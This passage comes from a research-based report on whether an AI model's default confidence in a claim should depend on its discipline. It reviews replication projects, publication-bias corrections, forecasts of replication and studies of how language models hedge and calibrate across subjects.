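| Experimental philosophy (2018) | 40 studies | About 70% | Slightly smaller |
| Preclinical cancer biology (2021) | 50 experiments from 23 papers | 46% | Median 85% smaller |

The success rates aren't fully comparable. The first two projects counted a replication as a success if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The cancer team required an effect to pass at least three of five criteria, and it included some original results that had found no effect. The rate can also vary within one project, depending on how success is measured. The 39% that the New York Times (2026) gives for the psychology project is based on the replicating teams' own judgment of whether they had succeeded.

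The first two projects suggested that economics was much more reliable than psychology, but SCORE found a slightly higher rate in psychology. Both results could be accurate for their own samples. The 2016 project covered only laboratory experiments, in which people typically trade or bargain for small sums, whereas SCORE's economics papers included finance and many observational studies. It's also possible that neither gap is real. With 11 successes out of 18, the true rate for laboratory economics could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 80%.

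Experimental philosophers borrow their methods from psychology, but their findings replicated about twice as often as those in the 2015 psychology project. One plausible reason is that their studies cost little, so researchers can use decent samples and quickly catch flukes. Although philosophers agree on little about their field's big questions, philosophy has the highest replication rate in the table. That rate covers only experimental philosophy, a small branch of the field.

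The cancer project shows how much the choice of studies can affect the measured replication rate. The team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but repeated only 50, partly because the papers left out essential details and some of the original authors didn't help. If the experiments they couldn't repeat were also less reliable, 46% is too high. In 2012, scientists at the drug company Amgen reported confirming only 6 of 53 landmark papers (11%), most of them about cancer. They didn't identify most of the papers, so nobody else can check whether 11% was too low.

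### Clinical medicine

Nobody has replicated a random sample of clinical trials. A large trial can cost millions, and once a treatment seems to work, it may be unethical to withhold it from half the patients. The evidence on how reliable trials are comes instead from those that other researchers later followed up for their own reasons.

In 2005, Ioannidis compared 49 of the most cited clinical studies of the previous 15 years or so with later research. Of these, 45 had reported that a treatment worked. Later research confirmed 20 of them, contradicted seven and found weaker effects for another seven. The remaining 11 had gone largely unchallenged. So about 59% of the properly retested claims were confirmed, close to the figure for laboratory economics.

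Study design was a much better guide to the reliability of these claims than the label "medicine". Later research contradicted or weakened five of the six non-randomised studies, including the ones on vitamin E, but only nine of the 39 randomised trials. However, the sample was small and included only famous studies, which may have become famous because their results were surprisingly good. If so, their results are more likely to be exaggerated than those of the average trial.

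Another approach is to measure how easily a trial's result could have changed. A fragile result would lose statistical significance if just a few patients had fared differently. *Significance, Fragility, and Robustness in Clinical Trials* examined 129 trials that compared two groups on a yes-or-no outcome. Among the significant results, about 40% were stable and strongly robust, and about 30% were highly fragile and only weakly robust. A fragile result may still be correct, so these figures can't be used as a replication rate.

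### Disagreement between measurements in physics

Physics has no replication rate like SCORE's either. But physicists measure the same quantities repeatedly and state an error for each measurement, so anyone can check whether the results differ by more than the errors allow. If the stated errors are right and follow a bell curve, two measurements should differ by more than about twice their combined error only 5% of the time.

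In 1987 the statistician Larry Hedges used this idea to compare particle physics with psychology. He took 13 sets of results from each field, where a set might be all the measurements of one particle's mass or all the studies of one psychological question. For each set, he divided the observed variance by the variance expected from the stated errors. A ratio of 1 would mean the stated errors were about right. The average ratio was about 2.1 in both fields.

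Hedges chose the sets as illustrations, so they can't establish that the two fields are equal. A much larger 2017 study by the physicist David Bailey covered 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, drawn from medicine, from nuclear and particle physics, and from comparisons between laboratories in fields such as chemistry and toxicology. Large disagreements were far too common in every field. Results five standard errors apart, which should almost never happen, occurred up to 100,000 times as often as the bell curve predicts. Medical researchers judged their errors about as well as physicists did.

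Both comparisons test whether researchers state their errors honestly and completely, which is a kind of calibration, but not how large those errors are. A free neutron, one outside an atomic nucleus, lasts about 880 seconds on average before it decays. For years, two ways of measuring that lifetime gave answers nearly ten seconds apart, several times more than their stated errors allowed. That is a bad failure by Hedges's measure, but the two answers differ by only about 1%. In social psychology, by contrast, researchers may disagree about whether an effect exists at all.

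An assistant can therefore be almost certain that a free neutron lasts about 15 minutes on average, but doubt a published lifetime with a stated uncertainty of less than a second. The right default confidence for physics depends on how precise the claim is.

Physicists' computer code doesn't seem unusually reproducible either. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* describes an attempt to reproduce seven articles in computational physics, with up to 40 hours of work on each. Every attempt succeeded only in part, because of missing code or data, conflicting software, and scripts that didn't match the published methods. Seven articles are too few to say much about physics, but Miske and colleagues met the same problems in the social sciences.

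### Publication bias

A meta-analysis, which pools the published studies on a question, will exaggerate the effect if studies that found nothing stayed unpublished. This usually leaves traces in the published results. Small studies report bigger effects than large ones, because a small study needs a big effect to reach significance, and results cluster just past the significance threshold. Statisticians can use these traces to estimate the missing results and correct the average effect.

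In a 2024 study, František Bartoš and colleagues did this for more than 68,000 meta-analyses from four fields. The table shows the median probability that an effect exists and the median effect size in standard deviations, before and after the correction.

| Field | Meta-analyses | Probability before | Probability after | Effect before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sciences | 199 | 99.8% | 70.7% | 0.62 | 0.43 |
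| Psychology | 605 | 98.9% | 55.7% | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Medicine | 67,386 | 38.0% | 29.7% | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Economics | 327 | 99.9% | 29.7% | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Bartoš and colleagues concluded that publication bias was worst in economics and mildest in medicine. Yet after correcting for that bias, the median probability that an effect exists is the same in both fields. The probability fell little in medicine because it was already low before the correction. Published averages therefore seem to need much less discounting in medicine than in economics, but an assistant would have no more reason to expect that an effect exists.

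Ranking the disciplines by how much the correction shrinks the effect changes the order again. It removed about 30% of the median effect in psychology and environmental science, 46% in medicine and 65% in economics.

The meta-analyses in medicine also had far fewer estimates, about nine each on average compared with about 280 in economics. Even a large bias is hard to detect with nine estimates, so medicine may look less biased than it is. Economists also tend to collect many estimates from each paper, and they often write meta-analyses about questions on which the literature disagrees. The bias in economics is still real, but it would be wrong to conclude that a typical claim in an economics textbook has a 30% chance of being true.

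### Reputation and measurement

Economics has a better reputation for rigour than most other social sciences. The Effective Altruism Forum writer discussed earlier rated modern microeconomics the best of the mainly observational fields. A SCORE participant, in *Most Published Research Findings Are Directionally Correct* (2026), thinks economics and political science "look the best" in the programme's results. Only some of the measurements support this reputation.

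| Measure | Where economics ranks |
|---|---|
| Data and code reproduce the result precisely | Ahead of political science and of the other four disciplines combined |
| Share of the median effect that survives replication | 2nd of 6 |
| Other analysts reach the same conclusion | 2nd of 3 |
| Replication is significant, by claim | 3rd of 6 |
| Replication succeeds, by paper | Last of 6 |
| Freedom from publication bias | Last of 4 |

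Economists seem to have earned their reputation for showing their work. Saunders says of political science and economics, "We're better at showing our work. We're not better at being right." The second sentence may be too harsh on economics, given how uncertain its last place is, but showing your work is clearly different from being right. An assistant that learned to trust economics from text praising its methods might be crediting economists mainly for showing their work.

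Education research has less prestige than economics, but it came first in SCORE's replications. That result is based on only 13 papers, many of them very large studies, so it isn't a good reason to trust education research more than other social sciences, though it does count against trusting it much less.

The usual ranking, with physics at the top and sociology near the bottom, has hardly been tested with replication. Nobody has drawn random samples of papers in physics, chemistry and sociology, repeated the studies and judged the results by the same criterion. SCORE's six disciplines are closely related, and it covered only positive, quantitative claims in fairly prominent journals. Comparing Bailey's measurements with SCORE's replication rates doesn't test the ranking either, because the first concern the size of errors and the second whether an effect shows up at all.

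The missing comparison matters little for core physics, which people use and test heavily, but more for new physics papers, the kind a replication project would sample.

### From a replication rate to the truth

A replication rate can be higher or lower than the probability that a finding is true. If 49% of papers replicate, an assistant that starts with 49% confidence in a finding could be too confident or not confident enough.

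A real effect can fail to replicate because it is smaller than the original study suggested. SCORE's replications were almost certain to detect effects of the original size, but if the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with the median sample of 545 would detect it only about 65% of the time. If every real effect is that size and 2.5% of false claims replicate by luck, about 75% of the claims must be real to produce a replication rate of 49%. If the replications could detect 95% of real effects, only about 51% of the claims would have to be real to produce the same rate. A discipline that studies small effects can therefore look less reliable than it is.

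A replication can also test something slightly different from the original. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama to prompt political reactions. Someone repeating it today could use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on why the original effect occurred, which researchers may not know. Such differences could help explain why 9.7% of papers showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Chance should produce only about 2.5% even if every claim were false.

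Conversely, a false causal claim can replicate if the original study and the replication share a flaw, as the two vitamin E studies probably did.

This also affects comparisons between disciplines. A discipline that mostly reports correlations from large surveys could have an excellent replication rate but often be wrong about causes. Another that runs small experiments could have a worse rate but be right about causes more often when its findings hold up. The first discipline deserves higher default confidence when a user asks whether two things are correlated, but the second may deserve it when the user asks what would happen if somebody changed one of them.

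## Whether the discipline predicts anything once the claim is known

Suppose an assistant had to forecast which of SCORE's 164 papers would replicate. How much would it help to know each paper's discipline?

An assistant given only the overall replication rate of 49.3% would forecast 0.493 for every paper. It would be off by 0.507 on the papers that replicated and by 0.493 on the rest, so its Brier score would be 0.493 × 0.507² + 0.507 × 0.493² = 0.493 × 0.507, or 0.250. In any group where a proportion p of papers replicates, forecasting p for every paper gives a score of p × (1 − p).

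The assistant now gets a separate rate for each discipline. The counts below come from *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, and some are fractions because teams tested several claims from some papers.

| Discipline | Papers replicated | Rate (p) | p × (1 − p) | Multiplied by number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 17.0 of 36 | 0.472 | 0.249 | 8.97 |
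| Economics | 10.2 of 24 | 0.425 | 0.244 | 5.87 |
| Education | 8.2 of 13 | 0.631 | 0.233 | 3.03 |
| Political science | 7.8 of 15 | 0.520 | 0.250 | 3.74 |
| Psychology | 28.4 of 58 | 0.490 | 0.250 | 14.49 |
| Sociology | 9.2 of 18 | 0.511 | 0.250 | 4.50 |
| Total | 80.8 of 164 | | | 40.60 |

Dividing 40.60 by 164 gives a Brier score of 0.248. Knowing the discipline improves the score by about 1%.

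Even that is too generous, because the assistant is forecasting the same papers that the rates came from. A fairer test is to forecast each paper from the other papers in its discipline. If we count every paper as either a success or a failure, this scores about 0.267, compared with 0.253 for forecasting each paper from all the other papers, whatever their discipline. Using the discipline therefore makes the forecasts slightly worse, because a rate based on one or two dozen papers is mostly noise.

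Knowing the discipline helps much more when the gap between disciplines' rates is wide. With the invented rates of 95% and 50% used earlier, knowing the discipline improved the score from 0.199 to 0.149.

For an even mix of two fields, the score improves by the square of half the gap between them. A gap of 45 points improves it by 0.051, a gap of 20 points by 0.010 and a gap of 10 points by 0.0025. Knowing the discipline could therefore be very informative for telling chemistry from sociology, but nearly useless for telling sociology from political science.

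### What researchers expected of each discipline

An assistant can't use SCORE's rates for papers that came out before those rates were measured, so it would have to rely on reputation. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) is a good test of how well that works. In August 2019, the study asked 226 people, most of them academics, to forecast SCORE's results.

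The forecasters predicted an average overall replication rate of 49%, which was almost exactly right. Their forecasts for individual disciplines were much less accurate. They expected economics to have the highest rate, at 58%, and psychology and education the lowest, at 42% each, but in SCORE's results education had the highest rate and economics the lowest.

If an assistant had applied the six forecasts to the 164 papers, its Brier score would have been about 0.257, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. SCORE's rates for single disciplines are too uncertain to rule out that economics is more reliable than education, but the forecasts didn't help with these papers.

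Gordon and colleagues suggest that forecasters probably anchored on earlier projects, in which laboratory economics had done much better than psychology. Forecasters interested in economics were also more optimistic about it than other forecasters, which wasn't true of any other discipline. An assistant that learned from what academics wrote before 2026 could easily have picked up the same ranking.

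### Better clues than the discipline

The strength of the original result predicts replication much better than the discipline does. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled 103 findings from four replication projects in experimental psychology, economics and social science. About 74% of findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher p-value. A result that only just reached significance may have done so partly by chance.

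Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have been right about 73% of the time. Forecasting 0.74 for the first group and 0.28 for the second gives a Brier score of about 0.198, which is 0.052 lower than forecasting the overall rate for every finding. That improvement is more than 20 times the improvement from using SCORE's disciplines. Both improvements rely on rates calculated from the same results they forecast, but chance has less opportunity to inflate the improvement with two rates for 103 findings than with six rates for 164 papers.

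Gordon and colleagues found no evidence that the link between p-values and replication differed between projects or fields. This favors a single standard, since it suggests that a p-value of 0.001 means about the same in economics as in psychology. However, with only four projects, they could have missed a real difference. The p-value may also be less useful outside experiments. For example, a survey of 100,000 people can produce a tiny p-value for an effect that comes entirely from a flaw in the survey.

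In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained statistical models on data from four replication projects. About 70% of the time, the models correctly predicted whether a result would replicate. Useful predictors included the original sample size, the effect size and whether the claim was about a simple effect or about one factor changing the effect of another. An assistant can find all of these in a paper's abstract or results, whatever the discipline.

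Surprise is another clue, since findings that raters considered more surprising replicated less often in the 2015 psychology project. People don't need much training to use this clue. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology PhD predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they also knew how strong the original evidence was.

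Even a one-sentence question from a user usually gives an assistant more to go on than the discipline. "Does holding a warm cup make people friendlier?" doesn't include a p-value or a sample size, but it does include the claim, and the assistant can judge how plausible that is.

### Forecasts by researchers

Researchers can also bet on replications in prediction markets, where they trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates. A price of 70 cents for a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 70%. The table compares several forecasts with the simplest alternative, always guessing the more common outcome. For example, if 57% of findings replicate, always predicting success will be right 57% of the time.

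| Forecast | Findings | Correct | Always guessing the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline's own rate, SCORE | 164 | 53% | 51% |
| Markets, four earlier projects | 103 | 73% | 50% |
| Surveys of the same traders | 103 | 66% | 50% |
| p-value rule, same findings | 103 | 73% | 50% |
| Markets, psychology classics | 28 | 64% | 57% |
| Markets, COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 69% | 66% |
| p-value rule, COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 76% | 66% |

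The markets in the four earlier projects predicted replication well, but no better than the p-value rule. Their prices were also too high, averaging 0.63 when only 49% of the findings replicated. Their predictions of failure were more reliable than their predictions of success. Only three of the 31 findings predicted to fail replicated, while about a third of those predicted to succeed failed.

*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers the psychology classics. The markets had a Brier score of 0.22, compared with about 0.245 for forecasting the overall replication rate of 57% for every study. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that markets have some ability to predict replication outcomes but aren't a good substitute for running the replications.

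In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts of hurried research that hadn't yet been peer reviewed. The prediction markets opened at prices based on the p-values. The opening prices gave the correct forecast for 76% of the 29 claims, and the final prices, after trading, for 69%. That is a difference of only two claims, but there's no sign that trading helped.

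Expertise didn't help much either. Marcoci and colleagues compared undergraduates with people who had more experience of evaluating research, most of whom had a postgraduate degree. After group discussion, the undergraduates' individual judgments were right 69% of the time, compared with 61% for the experienced participants. Neither knowledge of statistics nor experience with research on research reliably predicted who did well.

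SCORE had two teams collect forecasts for about 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used surveys and trading, while repliCATS had small groups discuss each claim and then revise their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports a median accuracy of 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS on 37 papers with known outcomes. Given one paper that replicated and one that didn't, both methods would rank the one that replicated higher about 76% of the time. The New York Times also puts the experts' accuracy at about three-quarters for a larger set of 132 replications.

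These forecasters knew the disciplines, so their results don't show how much the discipline adds to the other information they had. They do show that people who look at a claim can predict far better than SCORE's discipline rates. Much of their skill may come from the original statistics. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, researchers forecast 22 tests of new hypotheses, which had no original p-values, and showed little ability to predict the results. Marcoci and colleagues put their accuracy at 50%. The sample was small and the tests used an unfamiliar kind of statistics, so the missing p-values may not be the only reason for the poor forecasts.

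If the p-values do explain most of the forecasters' skill, an assistant could get most of the benefit by checking the statistics itself. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) supports this with a pooled sample in which it compared prediction markets with a statistical measure called predictive power. The measure's Brier score was 0.216 and the markets' was 0.220 (lower is better), even though the traders could draw on their knowledge of the topic, the authors' reputations and earlier replications.

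### Forecasts by machines

Early reports of machine forecasts made them sound better than they were. *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration* (2022) describes a market of software traders that had achieved 89.4% accuracy. That figure covered only about a third of the test findings, because the traders could decline to bet when they had too little information. Declining to answer is often sensible, but a user who asks about one of the other findings still needs a starting estimate.

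SCORE funded three machine systems designed to predict what human experts would say, using methods such as software markets and maps of how claims relate to each other. In *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026), the systems partly matched the spread of the experts' forecasts but could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* compared SCORE's human and machine forecasts with the results and found a median correlation of 0.23 (range −0.10 to 0.47). Even after ideal adjustments for over- and underconfidence, forecasts with that median correlation would improve the Brier score only from 0.250 to about 0.237, though this is still about five times the gain from knowing the discipline.

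A public competition has since tested newer methods. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams could use language models or any other automated method. They received each claim with details of the article and, where available, its effect size and p-value. The baseline was a Brier score of 0.25, which anyone can get by giving every claim a probability of 0.5.

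| Round | Teams | Claims | Claims that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top fifth of forecasts | Replicated, bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2025) | 10 | 132 | 52% | 0 | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 (2026) | 15 | 130 | 55% | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 (2026) | 15 | 41 | 46% | 8 | 61% | 29% |

According to the preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the teams' median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second, when they could train on the first round's results. Always predicting success would have been right 52% of the time in the first round and 55% in the second, so the median went from 1 point below that baseline to 8 points above it. The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before people rely on them to evaluate research.

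The third round is the most relevant to disciplines. Its claims came from a separate project on health behaviour, whereas those in the first two rounds came from SCORE. The teams could still separate strong claims from weak ones fairly well, but their probabilities were too high. The Center for Open Science suggests the teams may have anchored on the earlier replication rates, which were up to 10 points higher.

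If so, knowing the new field's replication rate would have helped with calibration, though not with discrimination. Forecasting 10 points too high on every claim adds 0.01 to the Brier score. But nobody knew the rate in advance, and the field's reputation might have misled the teams as badly as reputation misled the forecasters in 2019. With only 41 claims, chance could also explain much of the drop.

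The competition doesn't show what a general-purpose assistant can do by itself. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models by having them answer as if they were participants in the original experiments. If the simulated answers showed the original effect, that counted as a prediction that the study would replicate.

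The models' F1 scores ranged from 55% to 77%. F1 combines the share of the studies a model picks that belong in the target group with the share of that group that the model picks. Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored highest, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 67%. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because if half the studies in a test replicate, predicting success every time gives an F1 score of 67%.

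All four models are old, and newer ones are probably better at this. In a July 2026 post cited in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI models had likely caught up with the best human forecasters on a general forecasting test. That test isn't about replication, but an assistant that can forecast elections and prices that well should be able to learn more from a claim than just its discipline.

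### Subfields of psychology

Perhaps disciplines are too broad, and an assistant should use subfields instead. In the 2015 psychology project, half of the cognitive findings replicated but only a quarter of the social ones did. Forecasting the overall rate of 36% for every finding gives a Brier score of 0.231, and using the two subfield rates improves it to 0.216. This gain of 0.015 is about six times the gain from using SCORE's disciplines.

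However, part of that gap comes from study design. Cognitive psychologists more often test each person under every condition, which removes a lot of noise. An assistant that can see the design could base its confidence on that, and then it wouldn't trust a social psychology experiment with the same design less because of its field.

Subfield rates also depend heavily on which findings researchers choose to replicate. Chandrashekar and colleagues studied 28 classic articles from social psychology and research on judgment and decision making. The articles had a median of about 1,000 citations, and 57% of them replicated. An assistant that expected the 25% rate the 2015 project found for social psychology would have been much too pessimistic about them.

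Comparisons between psychology and its neighbours have the same problem. The blog Replication Index pooled 222 significant results from two projects and found replication rates of 37% in psychology and 51% in other social sciences. But the first project supplied 88 of those results, and 33% of them replicated. If the first project covered only psychology, about 45% of the psychology results in the second project replicated, and the gap between fields in the second project was about 6 points instead of 14.

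### Political slant

Most social scientists are on the left, and critics have long suspected that this makes them too lenient towards findings that suit liberals. If so, an assistant might use a finding's political slant to help judge how much to trust it.

Reinero and colleagues, some of whom disagreed about the answer, tested this in *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* (2020). They took 194 psychology articles whose findings other researchers had tried to replicate. Psychology doctoral students and members of the American public rated how liberal or conservative each abstract was. Liberal findings were no more or less likely to replicate than conservative ones, regardless of the rater's politics.

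They did find modest evidence that results with a stronger political slant, whether liberal or conservative, replicated less often, but the strength of the original statistics predicted replication more consistently. So an assistant has little reason to lower its confidence in a finding because liberals or conservatives would like it, and at most a weak reason to be more careful with politically charged findings in general.

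Replication wouldn't catch every effect of politics, though. In a 2024 working paper, the economist George Borjas and the sociologist Nate Breznau looked at 71 teams that had analysed the same data on whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams that opposed it, partly because they chose different statistical models. If a result came from a biased choice of model, a replication that uses the same model may well produce it again. To catch this, an assistant would need to check whether other reasonable analyses agree, which matters more than whether the paper is from sociology or economics.

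### How much weight the discipline deserves

Converting these clues into odds makes them easier to compare. The odds of replication were about 2.8 for findings with a low p-value and 0.39 for the rest, a ratio of 7.3.

| Comparison | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|
| Original p-value of 0.005 or less, against a higher one | 7.3 |
| Simple effect, against one factor changing another's effect (psychology) | 3.2 |
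| Cognitive psychology, against social psychology | 2.9 |
| Education, against economics (SCORE) | 2.3 |
| Field with a 95% rate, against one with a 50% rate (invented) | 19 |

Small samples probably produced most of the gap between education and economics, so the true ratio is likely much closer to 1. The rows also overlap, since cognitive psychology has more simple effects and low p-values than social psychology. An assistant that multiplied all three ratios would count some of the same evidence more than once.

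Within the social sciences, an assistant that knows a study's p-value, sample size and type of effect should give the discipline almost no weight. If it knows only the claim, the claim's plausibility is probably still a better guide than the discipline. If it knows only the discipline, it should put the chance of replication at about 50% in all six of SCORE's disciplines. Moving education up a few points and economics down a few would be defensible, but the difference would be too small for users to notice.

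The discipline could still matter when fields differ more widely. In an invented example, 95% of claims hold in one field and 50% in another, so the odds that a claim holds are 19 times higher in the first. If an assistant then sees a result in each field that triples the odds of a claim, the first claim goes from 95% to about 98% and the second from 50% to 75%. A gap of about 23 points remains even with good evidence about each claim.

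Routine measurements in chemistry may be so much more reliable than new findings in social psychology that the discipline would be a reasonable starting point for an unfamiliar claim an assistant has no time to look up. But no replication project has measured such a gap, and knowing that a claim is a routine measurement is more informative than knowing that it comes from chemistry. An assistant that knows whether a claim is a routine measurement or a surprising new result should use that first.

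## How well assistants judge their own answers in each discipline

An assistant can weigh these clues sensibly only if its confidence is somewhat related to how often it is right. Its confidence probably already varies between disciplines, even if nobody has given it a ranking of them, because assistants learn to write from human text. That text includes many research papers, and academics in some disciplines sound much surer than academics in others.

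### Hedging in academic prose

In *Stance and engagement*, Hyland (2005) searched 240 articles from leading journals in eight disciplines for hedges and for "boosters", words such as "clearly" and "demonstrate" that mark a claim as certain.

| Discipline | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 20.0 | 7.1 |
| Philosophy | 18.5 | 9.7 |
| Applied linguistics | 18.0 | 6.2 |
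| Sociology | 14.7 | 5.1 |
| Biology | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Physics | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Electrical engineering | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Mechanical engineering | 8.2 | 5.0 |

An assistant that treated hedges as a measure of doubt would learn roughly the traditional hierarchy of the sciences. That might be partly right, since authors presumably hedge more when they have more reason to be unsure. But philosophers also used the most boosters, so they would look very doubtful if the assistant went by hedges and very certain if it went by boosters.

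Hyland also interviewed researchers, and their reasons for hedging often had little to do with evidence. A biologist said that people who "nail their colours to the mast" may not get published. Hedging can also be a courtesy to colleagues. A sociologist, by contrast, wanted to sound committed "even when I'm uncertain".

Hedging habits also change over time. *Changing Times; Changing Texts* (Hyland, 2023) compared papers from 1965 and 2015 and found that hedges had become 36% rarer in applied linguistics and 21% rarer in sociology, but 14% more common in biology and 8% more common in electrical engineering. Sociologists are unlikely to have become that much more reliable while biologists became less so. Hyland suggests the changes may have occurred because social scientists do more quantitative work and more authors now learn an impersonal style of English as a second language. *"We find that…"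 changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing* (Yang and Guo) found that researchers in education, history, mechanical engineering and physics marked their certainty or doubt less often in 2020 than in 1960.

Counting words is also a crude method. Smirnova (2026), in *Hedging in hard and soft disciplines*, counted 81 hedges in eight disciplines and found more in the softer fields overall. Yet her figures for physics add up to about 12.7 per 1,000 words, slightly more than the 12.0 for history. Physicists write "possible" a lot, but often in phrases like "all possible values", which express no doubt. Mathematicians write "assume" when they set up a problem.

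How much a discipline hedges doesn't match its replication rate very well either. Marketing papers in Hyland's 2005 sample hedged about a third more than sociology papers, but SCORE's replication rates for business (47%) and sociology (51%) were too close to tell apart.

In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, read articles from eight journals and rate the strength of their claims from 1 to 10. It rated claims weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. Thelwall notes that the model might have been responding to the topic as well as the wording. If so, it was already applying different defaults to different disciplines.

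He also had the model rate each article's main claim separately in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, the claim was weakest in the discussion. A paper's abstract and discussion describe the same result, so the result's truth can't explain the difference. Paywalls often leave a model with only the abstract, which could make it too sure of findings in medicine or chemistry but not in sociology. The gap between disciplines would then widen for a reason unrelated to their reliability.

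Thelwall used one model and one publisher, and only 193 of the 1,217 humanities articles had all three ratings. These studies also don't test whether an assistant's own confidence follows the prose it learned from. Developers train their models further after they learn from that prose, which could weaken or reverse the effect.

An assistant's own hedges are hard to compare across subjects as well. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) measured how sure 13 models were when they used phrases such as "I think". The study sampled more answers to the same question and checked how many contradicted the original. The confidence behind a phrase was fairly stable within a set of questions but shifted between sets. Predicting GPT-5's confidence from the phrase was off by 0.11 on average within the same set and by 0.26 in a different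 one. An assistant that says "I think" in one answer about medicine and another about history may therefore not be equally sure of both.

### Confidence in exam answers

Asking models to state their confidence as a number avoids some of these problems. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models 1,500 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, and sorted the questions into six groups of 250. The models had to choose an answer and state their confidence from 0 to 100, and were not prompted to reason step by step.

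Cacioli measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Group of subjects | Average discrimination |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional (such as law, medicine and accounting) | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
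| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

Accuracy followed a different order, highest in the humanities (92.2%) and lowest in the applied subjects (82.8%). An average model would therefore get about 20 of the 250 humanities questions wrong and 43 of the applied ones, but its confidence would be a better guide to which applied answers were wrong. Cacioli suggests that applied questions often depend on a specific fact that a model has either learned or not, whereas in formal reasoning a chain of plausible steps can lead to a wrong answer.

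Turning this table into a policy would be a mistake. Only the applied group clearly stood out, and even it wasn't reliably ahead of factual recall. The data show no clear difference between the humanities and natural science. Individual models' patterns were also unstable. When Cacioli randomly split the questions in half, a model's profile across the six groups in one half correlated at only about 0.16 with its profile in the other.

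A model that was good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones in one subject was no more likely to be good at it in another subject from the same group than in a subject from a different group. This is a bigger problem for disciplinary defaults, because how well an assistant judges its answers in one natural science may be a poor guide to how well it does in another.

Cacioli ran most of these tests in March and April 2026, and newer models have come out since. They are probably more accurate, but they may not be better at noticing their mistakes. Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 27B had got wrong with at least 70% confidence, but its average confidence was 91% on the questions that it got wrong and Gemma 3 got right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident mistakes, but it was about 8 points less confident in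 the ones it repeated. Both upgrades improved discrimination, but only the Claude upgrade made the model less confident when it was wrong.

### Agreement with an answer key

All these scores measure agreement with an answer key. The key to a physics exam is nearly always true, but the key to a social psychology exam may only reflect what textbooks taught at the time. An exam from 2010 could easily have treated ego depletion as an established fact, and an assistant that confidently agreed would have got full marks.

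In the invented social psychology example given earlier, half the findings are true and the assistant reports 95% of them correctly. If it gives yes-or-no answers with 95% confidence, it looks perfectly calibrated against the answer key, with a Brier score of about 0.05. Against the truth, its score is about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50% every time. No exam marked with that key would reveal this overconfidence.

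High accuracy on humanities exams means only that the models usually picked the answer the examiners wanted. Exams measure how reliable an assistant is without measuring how reliable the field's own conclusions are.

Economics has a benchmark closer to live research. A University of Chicago panel regularly asks leading economists whether they agree with statements about policy and markets, and how confident they are. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) tested 15 models on 885 of these statements. The models chose the economists' most common answer 45% to 65% of the time. Their average confidence was 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists.

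The models did worse when the economists disagreed, but some barely lowered their confidence. When the spread of the economists' votes grew by one point on the five-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 25 percentage points and Grok 4.1's by only 7. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy was worst in contested parts of finance and macroeconomics. A single default confidence for all of economics would be too low for settled questions and too high for contested ones.

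Thirteen of the 15 models had a lower calibration error than the economists. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, ignoring its direction. Yet 14 of the 15 were more overconfident than the economists on average. Both can be true because the economists were overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others, which partly cancelled out in their average. The models' confidence still wasn't very useful, since only two had a Brier score below 0.25, the score for always stating 50% confidence.

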